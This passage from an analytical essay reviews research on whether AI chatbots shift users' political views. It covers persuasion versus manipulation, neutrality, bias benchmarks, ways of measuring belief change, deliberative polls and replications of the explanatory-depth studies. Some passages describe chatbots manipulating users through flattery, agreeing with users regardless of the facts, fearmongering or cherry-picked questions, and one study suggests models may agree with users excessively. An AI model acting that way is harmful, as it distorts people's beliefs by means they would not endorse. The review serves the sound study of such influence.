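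The amateur also expects to stay at 90% on average, but an observer who knows the amateur's record can predict a fall. The studies support the amateur only 56% of the time, so average confidence falls to 0.56 × 0.97 + 0.44 × 0.69, or about 85%. The studies are as accurate for the amateur as for the economist, and the fall is predictable because the amateur was too sure to begin with.

An honest chatbot that gives evidence to overconfident people should therefore lower their certainty on average, and if supporters are the more overconfident side, it should lower theirs more. A chatbot that attacks every belief would lower certainty just as reliably, so predictable movement alone proves neither steering nor honesty. If well-calibrated people, like the economist, also become less sure on average, something other than correction is happening.

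The argument does not apply to value judgments, such as how much weight someone gives to poverty relative to jobs. If a chatbot predictably made its users care less about poverty, nobody could defend that change by pointing to the users' past mistakes.

### Persuasion and manipulation

On Stray's account, whether a shift is acceptable depends on why people changed their minds. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to judge this by distinguishing rational persuasion from manipulation. Both are likely to shape, reinforce or change what people believe, prefer or do. Rational persuasion does so by giving people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, while manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage their decision-making.

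A chatbot that tells the minimum wage user about the CBO's range of estimates is using rational persuasion. It would be manipulating them if it said that someone as clever as they are would never fall for scare stories about jobs, even if the job losses did turn out to be small. El-Sayed and colleagues would call this a process harm, because the way the chatbot influences the user is wrong. Rational persuasion can still cause an outcome harm, which comes from the resulting belief or action. In their example, someone uses good reasons to persuade another person to feed a child a nutritious meal, and neither knows that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

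In practice, the two kinds of influence are mixed. A fitness coach may cite sound medical research and shame the client about their body in the same session. Politeness builds trust, which makes people both more open to good arguments and easier to manipulate. The researchers' list of mechanisms includes flattery, agreeing with the user regardless of the facts, fearmongering, anchoring people on a starting point, and cherry-picking.

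Cherry-picking makes slanted questions hard to judge. The user may find every question about job losses reasonable, but cannot assess a question about poverty that the chatbot never asked. The definition based on endorsable reasons therefore has to cover how the chatbot selects its questions as well as the reasons themselves. One could test this by telling users afterwards how the chatbot chose its questions, showing them what it left out, and asking whether they stand by their new view.

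A chatbot could also steer by deciding for the user what they would endorse. OpenAI's rules of October 2026, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, allow a model to raise overlooked consequences and help users reflect, but not to treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as the user's decision. Under these rules, a chatbot could ask the minimum wage user about poverty, but it could not argue for the increase on the assumption that a thoughtful person would end up supporting it.

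Some people will feel that even a well-reasoned challenge to their politics is disrespectful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ideas of respect that explain why others would disagree. On the first, respecting people means respecting their ability to examine and revise their views, so giving them valid reasons is respectful. On the second, it also means respecting the views themselves, if people reached them reasonably and the views are part of who they are. Only the first is easy to reconcile with trying to reduce overconfidence. It is the better fit for forecasts about jobs, which few people would call part of their identity, but the second applies more strongly to religious or moral convictions.

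### Is political neutrality possible at all?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no AI system can fully avoid favouring some political viewpoints over others. They argue that neutrality itself rests on values that not everyone shares, such as tolerance and civility, and that no point on the political spectrum is neutral, because a moderate view is still a political view. They also argue that doing nothing favours whichever side is already stronger, and that nobody can confirm a system is neutral, because its effects are uncertain and its makers' intentions are hidden. Their technical reasons are that people's biases enter the model through its training data and the human ratings used to tune it, and that a model that is neutral on average may still be biased in a particular answer.

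The point about moderate views applies to the hundred people above. A chatbot that draws everyone towards 50 treats both sides alike but still favours the centre. Someone at 90 with well-founded forecasts and settled values has no reason to move. So it matters that Li and colleagues told their questioning chatbot not to try to make users less extreme.

The other arguments are weaker. Patten accepts the complaint that neutrality rests on values. He argues that a state has reason to be neutral because people should have a fair opportunity to live by their own ideas, and he grants that this reason is not itself neutral. A chatbot company can say the same. If doing nothing favours the strong, then every action or inaction favours somebody, and we can no longer use the word "neutral" to choose between chatbots. Nobody can know a chatbot's effects in advance, but a randomized experiment can estimate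 its average effects.

Fisher and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and they propose eight ways to approximate it. The table applies these to the minimum wage.

| Approximation | What it would mean here | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The chatbot declines to answer | Users get frustrated and may miss useful information |
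| Avoidance | It gives a related fact, such as the current minimum wage | The fact can look like an endorsement of the current policy |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | Somebody must decide what is reasonable, and answers get long |
| Output transparency | It takes a side and labels the answer as slanted | The slant can still influence people |
| Uniform neutrality | It gives the same answer whoever asks | The shared answer may be biased, and it ignores personal needs |
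| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors the user's own leaning | Users hear less from the other side |
| System transparency | The company publishes the model's known biases | Users who know of a bias may still be swayed by it |
| Neutrality through diversity | People choose among chatbots with different leanings | Contradictory answers may confuse them |

Several of these would do little about overconfidence. Reflective neutrality would probably make it worse, because an overconfident user would get a chatbot that leans the same way. Reasonable pluralism and uniform neutrality are more promising, and a chatbot can combine them by presenting the main views in the same way to supporters and opponents.

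The researchers also tested models available at the time, and the differences between them support the idea that neutrality comes in degrees. On questions of political opinion, OpenAI's GPT-4o presented several viewpoints in 99.3% of its answers, while R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took a side in about 21%. GPT-4o labelled the answers, and human checkers agreed with its labels 75% of the time, so small differences between models would mean little.

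Fisher and colleagues acknowledge some objections. Neutrality of justification, in which the reasons for a rule do not assume that one way of life is best, may be possible for people who accept the values it rests on, such as tolerance. Many users would rather have a model that takes their side. Each approximation of neutrality also gives something up, so choosing among them is itself a political decision.

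### False balance

A chatbot that gives each side equal room can mislead people when the evidence is lopsided. Equally long paragraphs for and against the claim that humans are warming the climate would suggest that scientists are evenly divided, and users who were rightly sure might begin to doubt. In a study that measured only average certainty, their doubt would look like reduced overconfidence.

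The usual reply is to reserve balance for questions that evidence cannot settle. Stray and colleagues' definition covers questions like "do you favor carbon taxes?" but not whether climate change is occurring. Anthropic similarly asks Claude to be factually accurate on every topic and to offer several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Equal treatment then means holding both sides' factual claims to the same standard, even if one side's claims do much worse.

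Stray would still have a chatbot sometimes present the case for a fringe view. It needn't hedge every time someone mentions the shape of the earth, but with a user who believes the earth is flat, it should present the best arguments for that view alongside the arguments against. He thinks leaving them out would be disrespectful, and he hopes the case for a round earth will prove more convincing. He wants equality between people, not between their ideas. This is a reasonable way to talk to someone who already believes the earth is flat, but as a default for everyone it would spread doubts that most users never had.

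The reply works less well when experts disagree about the facts. Somebody has to decide which questions are settled, and the effect of the minimum wage is less settled than climate science but isn't purely a question of values. Giving one paragraph to a prediction of heavy job losses and another to a prediction of none would look balanced, but it would leave out what economists know about how likely each outcome is. The user would learn more from the CBO's central estimate and its range.

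## How influence on people's views is measured

To find out whether a chatbot steers people, researchers can either grade its answers to a large number of political requests or ask people for their views before and after they talk to it. The political bias tests that OpenAI and Anthropic publish use the first method. They are cheap to repeat whenever a new model comes out, but they don't involve users, so they can't show whether anyone changed their mind.

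### Testing a model's answers

A paired-prompt test sends a model two requests that differ only in the political side they take, such as a request for an essay in favour of a $15 minimum wage and a request for one against it. If the first essay is three detailed paragraphs and the second is a few bullet points, the model has treated the two sides unequally. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 such pairs, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, from formal essays to jokes. Another model graded whether the two answers were equally helpful and well supported, whether they acknowledged the opposing view, and whether the tested model had refused either request.

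On the first of these, which Anthropic calls even-handedness, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96%, two Claude models scored 95% and 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that newer Claude models have reached 99%. The site also ran its own small test, in which a judge from outside Anthropic rated two Claude models even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 mirrored prompt pairs. With so few pairs, even a perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of about 8%.

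A model can score high for even-handedness without showing each user both sides. The model that acknowledged opposing views most often in Anthropic's test did so in only 46% of its answers. A model that wrote excellent one-sided essays for either side on request would count as perfectly even-handed. But if supporters of the wage rise asked only for the case in favour and opponents asked only for the case against, both groups might become more certain.

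OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) addresses part of this problem by varying how the user asks. It uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, and emotionally charged in either direction. The neutral question on the Mexican border is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative one opens with the claim that the country is being invaded. A grader model checks the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying it, giving political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without good reason.

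OpenAI's models showed little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate bias on charged ones, especially charged liberal ones. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models. OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed any sign of political bias. That figure includes answers about recipes and computer code, so the share among political answers must be higher. If about 4% of responses concerned politics, roughly the proportion in Zu's collections of conversations, the share among those responses would still be below 0.3%.

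An issue-bias test, which doesn't need pairs, asks a model for many texts on an issue and counts how many are for, against or neutral. Röttger and colleagues built *IssueBench* (2025) for this purpose from millions of realistic requests for help with writing. Using many different requests keeps the result from depending on the wording of any one of them. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a test of this type before the 2026 Swedish election. The researchers gave six models 77 writing tasks on 107 issues, sorted about 148,000 texts by stance, and compared them with the parties' positions. No party benefited consistently, and most models were near the middle of Swedish politics. GPT was mostly neutral, while Grok stood out on migration, crime and gender.

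Other tests of the same companies' products have found different results. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) describes a *Washington Post* analysis in which ChatGPT most often presented left-leaning arguments. The tests covered different countries and questions, and probably different versions of the model, so their results don't strictly contradict each other.

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive* that a model's measured political lean also depends on the task. When they told models to pretend to be American voters and answer survey questions with a single word, OpenAI's GPT-4o came closest to a consistent partisan, on the liberal side. For a later version of the paper, they collected political questions that people had asked older GPT models. Three other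 models judged the original answers and those of five rival models. They judged about 81% of the GPT answers neutral, and all five rivals leaned more liberal on balance.

An average can also hide many slanted answers. In that comparison, Aldahoul and colleagues subtracted the share of conservative answers from the share of liberal ones, and got 6 points for the older GPT models and 7 for Grok. But about 34% of Grok's answers took a side, compared with 19% of the GPT models' answers. Grok gave more of both liberal and conservative answers, which largely cancelled out in the subtraction.

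All of these scores depend on the grader. The three judges in that study agreed unanimously on only about 52% to 64% of answers. Anthropic found that its grader and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar test agreed 85% of the time. Agreement between models is reassuring only if they aren't making the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Users can also judge the models themselves. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by Andrew Hall and two coauthors in which users overwhelmingly perceived some of the most popular models as left-leaning.

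Companies have political reasons to publish such scores. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic released its method while the Trump administration was stepping up a campaign against "woke AI". A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. These principles concern the model rather than its effect on users, so a company could meet them without knowing whether its chatbot changes anyone's views.

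How slanted an answer is doesn't reliably predict whether it will change a user's mind. Anthropic's test also grades only one answer to one short prompt, so it would miss a slant that emerged over several messages.

### Measuring change in people

Suppose four people rate their support for raising the minimum wage on a scale from 0 to 10, then talk to a chatbot and rate their support again. The table shows three possible outcomes.

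| | Before | Moving apart | Trading places | Moving together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (Democrat) | 8 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Ben (Democrat) | 6 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Carl (Republican) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Dee (Republican) | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Average signed change | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average absolute change | | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Spread (standard deviation) | 2.2 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Party gap | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 |

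Signed change is the second rating minus the first, and its average across the group is the net shift. The net shift is zero in all three cases, although everyone has moved two points. Absolute change ignores direction, so it shows how far people moved but not whether they moved apart or together. The spread and the party gap show whether they moved apart or together, but neither changes when people trade places within their parties. In that case, only the absolute change shows that anyone moved.

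Random differences between people's first and second answers inflate the average absolute change, although they cancel out in a signed average. If half the group happened to answer one point higher the second time and the other half one point lower, the average absolute change would be 1 even without any influence. Researchers therefore have to compare it with the absolute change among people who didn't discuss the policy.

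All the figures in the table describe stances. Researchers can calculate the same four statistics for certainty, but only if they ask about it separately.

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, measured change relative to the side that the AI took. Their 304 American participants each judged 24 statements, half of them factual claims and half opinions, on a slider from 0 to 100. The slider could not stop at 50, so everybody had to lean one way. Participants then read an AI-written response and moved the slider again. The researchers subtracted 50 from each rating, which gives a belief *x* between −50 and 50, and calculated two measures:

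belief shift = *a* × (*x* after − *x* before)

belief switch = 1 if *x* before and *x* after have opposite signs, and 0 otherwise

Here *a* is 1 if the AI supported the statement and −1 if it opposed it. If a user rates "Congress should raise the minimum wage" at 20, reads an argument in favour, and then rates it at 40, their belief has gone from −30 to −10, a shift of 20 with no switch. Moving to 60 instead would be a shift of 40 and a switch.

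When an AI argues different sides to different people, opposite changes in their views cancel out in the average signed change but not in the average belief shift. If arguments in favour raise support by 20 points and arguments against lower it by 20, the average signed change is zero, but the average belief shift is 20 points.

The two measures gave different results when Wu and colleagues compared confident and hedged AI responses. Highly confident responses moved people further towards the AI's side, by an average of 13.2 points against 10.6 for hedged ones, but did not make them significantly more likely to switch sides. Responses in a plain tone, with neither hedging nor emphatic claims, had the largest effect on both measures.

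The researchers also sorted the outcomes into five types. In 21% of cases, people switched to the AI's side. In 29%, the AI agreed with them and they moved further in the direction they already leaned. The AI disagreed and people softened their view without changing sides in only 9% of cases, and this outcome is the closest to reduced overconfidence. In 22%, people didn't move, and in 19% they moved away from the AI's position, partly because some had misunderstood which side it was on.

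These percentages are hard to attribute to the AI. No group rated the statements twice without reading a response, so some of the changes may be random. The slider also measures certainty only for factual claims, since for opinions it measures how far people agree. Belief shift can't be calculated for a non-directive chatbot, which takes no side and so has no value of *a*.

### Compared with what?

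The measured effect of a chatbot conversation depends on what it is compared with. Suppose people who discuss the minimum wage with a chatbot for half an hour end up with an average certainty of 70 out of 100. Similar people who did nothing average 75, those who used a search engine average 70, and those who scrolled through social media average 80. The conversation lowered certainty by five points compared with doing nothing and by ten compared with social media, but made no difference compared with using a search engine.

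Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that studies of how chatbots affect society should compare using them with whatever people would otherwise have been doing. In studies of knowledge, the choice of comparison changes the result. In experiments on US crime rates and vaccine safety, people who used ChatGPT had more accurate beliefs than people who did no research, but were no more accurate than people who searched the internet. A later British study with newer chatbots and more topics found the same. Results are mixed when chatbots are compared with scientific information written by experts, and chatbots have sometimes done worse.

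The best comparison depends on what the researchers want to know. Comparing a chatbot with no information shows whether it can change people's views at all. Comparing it with a search engine is more informative about people who would have looked up the minimum wage anyway. For people who would have spent the time on social media, the relevant comparison is social media, but Tappin says only that chatbots' persuasive advantage is smaller against written text, such as a post, than against nothing. Nobody knows exactly what chatbot use replaces, and the alternatives will change as chatbots spread.

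The same problem arises in the European Union's AI Act, which bans manipulative techniques that cause people to take a decision they "would not have otherwise taken", if significant harm results or is likely. Tappin points out that neither the Act nor its guidelines specify what that decision should be compared with. A court would have to decide whether "otherwise" means with no AI, with a different chatbot, or with the other information available to the person.

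### Deliberative polls as a standard

Measures of change show how much people's views changed, but not whether the change was good. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose judging the change by comparing it with how views change when citizens discuss the same policies with each other under good conditions.

Their standard is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s. Organizers survey a random, representative sample of citizens about their views. Participants then receive balanced briefing materials, discuss the policies in structured small groups, and question experts who disagree with one another. Afterward, the organizers survey them again. The aim is to find out what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab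 has run more than 150 of these polls.

Hewitt and colleagues used four large American deliberative polls. Three came from the America in One Room series: a 2019 poll, from which they took questions on taxes and benefits; a 2021 poll on climate and energy; and a 2022 poll on democratic reform. The fourth was a forum that Meta commissioned in 2023 on how chatbots should behave. The four polls provided 65 proposals, including a wealth tax, $1,000 a month for every adult, and making chatbots as human-like as possible.

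They then recruited 4,088 Americans online and randomly assigned each to one of twelve topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Participants rated the proposals on their topic from 0 to 10, talked to the model, and rated the proposals again. Three quarters discussed their topic, and the rest talked about travel. The policy discussions lasted ten minutes on average. The researchers didn't tell the models to persuade anyone, and their only instruction for the policy discussions was not to reveal the model's name or maker.

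About 44% of the people who discussed policy said the conversation changed their views. Their ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points in either direction on the America in One Room proposals and 1.30 on the chatbot proposals. For each proposal, the researchers compared the net shift after the chatbot conversations with the net shift in the original poll. Proposals that gained more support in the polls also tended to gain more from the chatbots, both for America in One Room (*p* = 0.02) and for the chatbot questions (*p* = 0.01). The *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real relationship. The correlation persisted when the researchers analyzed people separately by party or starting view.

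Shifts in support can be correlated across proposals even when a chatbot and a poll move people in different directions. Suppose a poll raised support for three proposals by 1, 2 and 3 points, and a chatbot changed it by −1, 0 and 1. The two sets of shifts are perfectly correlated because the chatbot's shift is always two points lower than the poll's, but the chatbot lowered support for the first proposal and left the second unchanged. So the correlation shows that the chatbots and the polls tended to produce their more positive shifts on the same proposals, not that they moved support in the same direction each time.

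The travel group showed no significant correlation with the polls (*p* = 0.46 and 0.26), and Hewitt and colleagues conclude that the policy discussions themselves caused the pattern. That is plausible, but a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another don't prove that the groups differ. The travel group, with roughly 85 people per topic, was a third as large as the discussion group, so its averages were noisier and a real correlation would have been harder to detect. A direct test of whether the two correlations differ would be more convincing.

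In the polls, the standard deviation of people's ratings fell by about 0.13 points. After the chatbot conversations it rose, by 0.11 on the America in One Room proposals and 0.10 on the chatbot ones. The rise was statistically significant compared with the same people's earlier ratings, but not compared with the travel group (*p* = 0.07), so some of it may come from answering twice. The gap between the parties' average ratings shrank by 0.31 in the polls but hardly changed after the chatbot conversations (a rise of 0.03, *p* = 0.71). The researchers had not preregistered the test of the party gap. These results don't show that chatbots polarize people, but the chatbots did not bring people together as the polls had.

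Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may have agreed with users more than political opponents in a discussion group would, but they did not confirm this. A simpler difference is that participants in a deliberative poll hear from people who disagree with them and all receive the same balanced briefing, while each chatbot user had a separate conversation that could follow their own questions.

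The six models had similar effects, even though participants rated them quite differently and found GPT-5 less accurate, compelling and enjoyable than most. But only about 43 people discussed each of the 12 topics with each model, so the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences.

Hewitt and colleagues give three reasons for using the deliberative poll as a standard. First, people who disagree about the minimum wage can still agree that a process is fair, so nobody has to decide in advance which way views should move. Second, participants learn about the subject, so any changes in their views are better informed. Third, participants change their minds mainly for reasons they recognize as good, which fits the idea of endorsable reasons. The first reason seems most important to me, since most other ways to judge influence on a contested question begin by assuming an answer to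 it.

The standard has limits, several of which the researchers acknowledge. No choice of briefing materials is entirely free of bias. The polls were all American, and the ideal behind them comes from Western liberal democracy. They also go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. A chatbot that gave users a relevant fact missing from the briefing might do better than the poll but score worse. For these reasons, Hewitt and colleagues advise against training models to match the polls. The comparison works better as a warning. If a chatbot moves people in the opposite direction from a poll, someone should find out why. A close match is weaker evidence of good influence, because a chatbot could produce the same average shift through flattery or selective facts.

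The comparison also uses only ratings of support, so it leaves open whether the conversations reduced anyone's overconfidence.

### Influence without instructions to persuade

Potter and colleagues' experiment on voting intentions suggested that models can influence people without being asked to. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested this with history summaries instead of conversations. They randomly assigned 1,912 Americans to read about two events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to the creation of ethnic studies departments. Some read text from Wikipedia, and others read default, liberal or conservative summaries that the researchers had requested from GPT-4o. All the summaries were factually accurate but differed in framing and emphasis. Participants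 then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

Readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47 and readers of the default AI summaries 3.57, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations. Readers of the liberal summaries averaged 3.67 and readers of the conservative ones 3.36. The paper describes the default result as a shift from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one, which overstates a difference of a tenth of a point. The default summaries had no statistically significant effect among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately, although effects are harder to detect in smaller groups.

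Shu and colleagues attribute the difference to a latent bias in the model, but the experiment compared the model's text with Wikipedia, which is not a perfectly neutral baseline. It shows that replacing one with the other can change opinions slightly, but not which is closer to neutral. The effect may also be limited to unfamiliar subjects. In *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026), Karell says that the effects were modest and that well-known events, such as the September 11 attacks, would probably have produced none. The minimum wage may be more like these events, because many people already have firm views on it.

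The first version of the paper by Aldahoul and colleagues reported a larger effect from conversations. The researchers measured the political leanings of 31 models and picked ones with extreme positions on particular topics. They then asked about 1,500 people for their views on four policy questions, giving them a chatbot for only some of the questions. People were about 5 percentage points more likely to take the model's side when they talked to it, even though most of their messages were requests for information. However, they spent a median of 225 seconds on questions with a chatbot and only 16 on questions without one, so some of the difference may have come from thinking for longer.

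A new experiment in the later version of the paper did not find this effect. Aldahoul and colleagues recruited 1,523 people and randomly varied whether the model for each topic leaned liberal or conservative, and whether it was told to argue for that side. Extra thinking time could not produce a false effect in this design, because it would not push people towards liberal positions with one model and conservative positions with another. Models told to argue a side were clearly persuasive. Models that just discussed the topic had an estimated effect of −0.2 percentage points, with an uncertainty range that excluded the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. A chatbot told to present both sides also made no detectable difference compared with no conversation.

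The later paper reports that chatbots moved people's views by 3.5 points on average, but that figure combines models that were and weren't told to argue, and the ones told to argue account for the effect. The researchers measured views right after a three-minute conversation, so the study does not rule out small effects that build up over months of use. They chose the models without instructions because tests of their answers had shown strong political leanings, but people who talked to those models did not move toward those leanings.

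## Asking people to explain, and having a model explain for them

A chatbot can make someone doubt a belief without giving an opinion, by asking them to explain how the policy works. Someone sure that a $15 minimum wage would destroy jobs may discover, while describing what an employer would do, that they don't know why the employer would cut staff instead of raising prices. The idea comes from research on the illusion of explanatory depth. In most of that research, people type explanations into a survey, so it tests the explanation exercise without a chatbot.

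### The illusion of explanatory depth

Rozenblit and Keil described the illusion in 2002, after a dozen studies of how well people understand things like zippers and can openers. As *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure, participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated their understanding of how 48 items work, wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them, and rated their understanding again. On average the second rating was lower. Participants then tried to answer a question that requires knowledge of the mechanism, such as how to pick a cylinder lock, and read an expert's explanation before giving a final rating.

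People overrated their understanding of devices and natural processes more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or recipes. Yılmaz (2021), in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth in Moral Versus Non-Moral Issues*, reviews the reasons Rozenblit and Keil proposed. You can easily tell whether you know the capital of Brazil, but it is hard to say in advance what a full explanation of a lock would contain, so you can't easily tell that yours is incomplete. People also seldom have to explain anything in full, so they have few past failures to learn from. And they confuse what they can see with what they know, as the visibility of a device's parts was the best predictor of overconfidence. When Lawson later asked people to add the missing parts to a drawing of a bicycle, almost half got it wrong, and expert cyclists did no better than anyone else.

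Understanding a policy, like understanding a lock, requires knowing how it works, not just recalling a fact such as the name of a capital city. Most people can say what the minimum wage is and which workers it should help, and they can easily mistake this for knowing how employers would react to an increase.

### From explaining to moderation

Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, took the procedure into politics. Their argument has three steps:

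1. Trying to explain how a policy works lowers perceived understanding.
2. Lower perceived understanding makes people less certain of their stance.
3. Less certain people take a less extreme stance.

In Fernbach and colleagues' Experiment 1, 198 Americans rated their understanding of six policies, including a flat tax, a higher retirement age and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. They then explained two of the policies in writing. After each explanation, they rated their understanding again and reported their stance and how certain they were of it. Average perceived understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 out of 7. The researchers measured extremity, from 0 to 3, as how far a stance was from the middle of a seven-point scale. Among the 87 people who had also given their stance at the start, average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28.

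Those 87 participants might have given a milder answer the second time only because they felt they should after a poor explanation. The other 111 first gave their stance after explaining, so they had no earlier answer to soften. Their average extremity was 1.19, which is strong evidence against this objection.

The moderation is small, though. If explaining shrank every stance by the same proportion, people would keep 1.28/1.41, or about 91%, of their distance from the midpoint. The hundred people in the earlier example, whose support for a wage rise averaged 62 out of 100, would then average about 61.

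Experiment 2 tested whether explaining in particular made the difference or whether any hard thinking would have the same effect. Of 112 people, 47 explained how policies work and 65 listed reasons for their stance. People can give a reason without knowing how a policy works. For example, "Nobody who works full time should be poor" is a reason to raise the minimum wage, but giving it requires no idea of what employers would do. Explaining lowered both perceived understanding and extremity, as before. Listing reasons left extremity unchanged and lowered perceived understanding slightly, mainly among people who could not think of a reason. But the crucial comparison, between the changes in extremity in the two groups, was right at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

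In Experiment 3, 92 people either explained a policy or listed reasons, then decided what to do with a 20-cent bonus. They could keep it, turn it down, or give it to a group campaigning for or against the policy. Among people with the most extreme stances, those who had listed reasons were more likely to donate than those who had explained the policy. Fernbach and colleagues conclude that explaining made people less willing to give. However, everyone did one of the two writing tasks, so the same gap would have appeared if listing reasons had made people more willing.

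Certainty is the outcome that matters most here, and the evidence on it is thin. Fernbach and colleagues measured it only in Experiment 1, and only after people had explained, so they never observed it falling. Their evidence is correlational. People whose perceived understanding had dropped further were less certain afterwards (*r* = 0.31, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), and less certain people had much less extreme stances (*r* = −0.75 between uncertainty and extremity). Explaining could have produced this pattern, but it could also have arisen if people who had never been very sure held milder views and more readily admitted how little they understood.

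### The replications

Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated Experiment 2 twice, with samples of 306 and 405, and Experiment 3 once, with a sample of 343. They preregistered all three studies, which were roughly three to four times the size of the originals. Perceived understanding fell again after people explained the policies, but the extremity of their positions did not change, and none of the key effects were statistically significant. Only one of these effects survived a further check for whether an effect is so small that the original sample could hardly have detected it. They did reproduce an older finding that people hold a belief more strongly after justifying it.

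The exercise seems to have backfired in Hong Kong in the aftermath of political conflict there. Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, studied 5,139 people and more controversial policies, and found that views were more extreme when people set out their understanding of a policy. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in a public register of replications, marks both teams' work as failures to replicate.

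Less formal attempts have had more mixed results. At best, they suggest that explaining works for policies people judge by their consequences but not for ones they judge by deeply held values, though the findings change direction between studies in a way that looks more like noise than a reliable exception. *The Illusion of Understanding of Complex Policies* (Hu, 2018), presented at a student research symposium at Brown University, reported this pattern, but the effect vanished when the two kinds of policy appeared together. Steven Sloman, one of the original researchers, later told Yılmaz about three follow-up studies. In one, explaining lowered both perceived understanding and extremity on consequence-based issues but not on value-based ones. In another, perceived understanding fell only on the value-based issues. In the last, stances on consequence-based issues became more extreme. The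 exception would also not easily explain Crawford and Ruscio's results, because people could well judge the policies in Experiment 2, such as cap-and-trade and the flat tax, by their consequences.

Yılmaz tested the same distinction in Turkey with groups of 241 and 250, using value-laden issues such as abortion and drier ones such as daylight saving time. Explaining did not moderate stances more than listing reasons did on either kind of issue. The written answers suggest this was because many people explained very little. In the first study, 40 of the 102 people in the explanation group did not describe a mechanism for any of their four policies. Most of the others described a mechanism for only one or two, usually with a single link between cause and effect.

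If many people defend their stance when asked to explain how a policy works, they are doing the exercise that strengthens beliefs. That might be part of what happened in Hong Kong, where the issues were more heated. In that case, a chatbot would also have an advantage over a survey form, since it could detect that a user had justified the policy instead of explaining it, and ask again.

### What the drop in understanding measures

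The claim that explaining lowers perceived understanding has held up much better than the claim about extremity. Humiston (2023), in *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion*, an MIT graduate thesis, reproduced the drop with a far larger sample than earlier studies. Voelkel and colleagues (2018), in *I know that I know nothing*, found it even on issues people cared about. They had 492 Americans each pick the three most important of ten policies. Perceived understanding fell by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale among those who explained mechanisms, and did not change significantly among those who listed reasons. Yılmaz is the exception, reporting a drop after explaining, but not one significantly larger than the drop after listing reasons.

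It is less clear that the drop reflects what people learn about the policy they tried to explain. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023), people rated six things, explained one of them, and then rated all six again. A comparison group copied out a description of a bedroom instead. One experiment used only mechanical devices, and another mixed devices with natural phenomena and two policy questions, about how legal immigration affects the US job market and how trade with China affects the average American.

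| | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices: the one people explained | 3.47 | 3.11 | 0.36 |
| Devices: the other five | 3.47 | 3.03 | 0.44 |
| Devices: copied a paragraph | 3.56 | 3.37 | 0.19 |
| Mixed topics: the one people explained | 4.07 | 3.86 | 0.21 |
| Mixed topics: the other five | 4.01 | 3.59 | 0.42 |
| Mixed topics: copied a paragraph | 4.10 | 3.95 | 0.15 |

People who struggled to explain one thing felt they knew less about the others too, even across subjects as different as speedometers and snow. Copying out a paragraph about furniture also lowered people's ratings of their own knowledge, by about half as much as explaining a device did. Meyers and colleagues mention earlier evidence that people tend to give higher ratings the first time they are asked than they do later, whatever happens in between. Some of the 0.37-point fall in Fernbach and colleagues' first experiment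 probably has the same cause, because everyone in it explained something and there was no comparison group.

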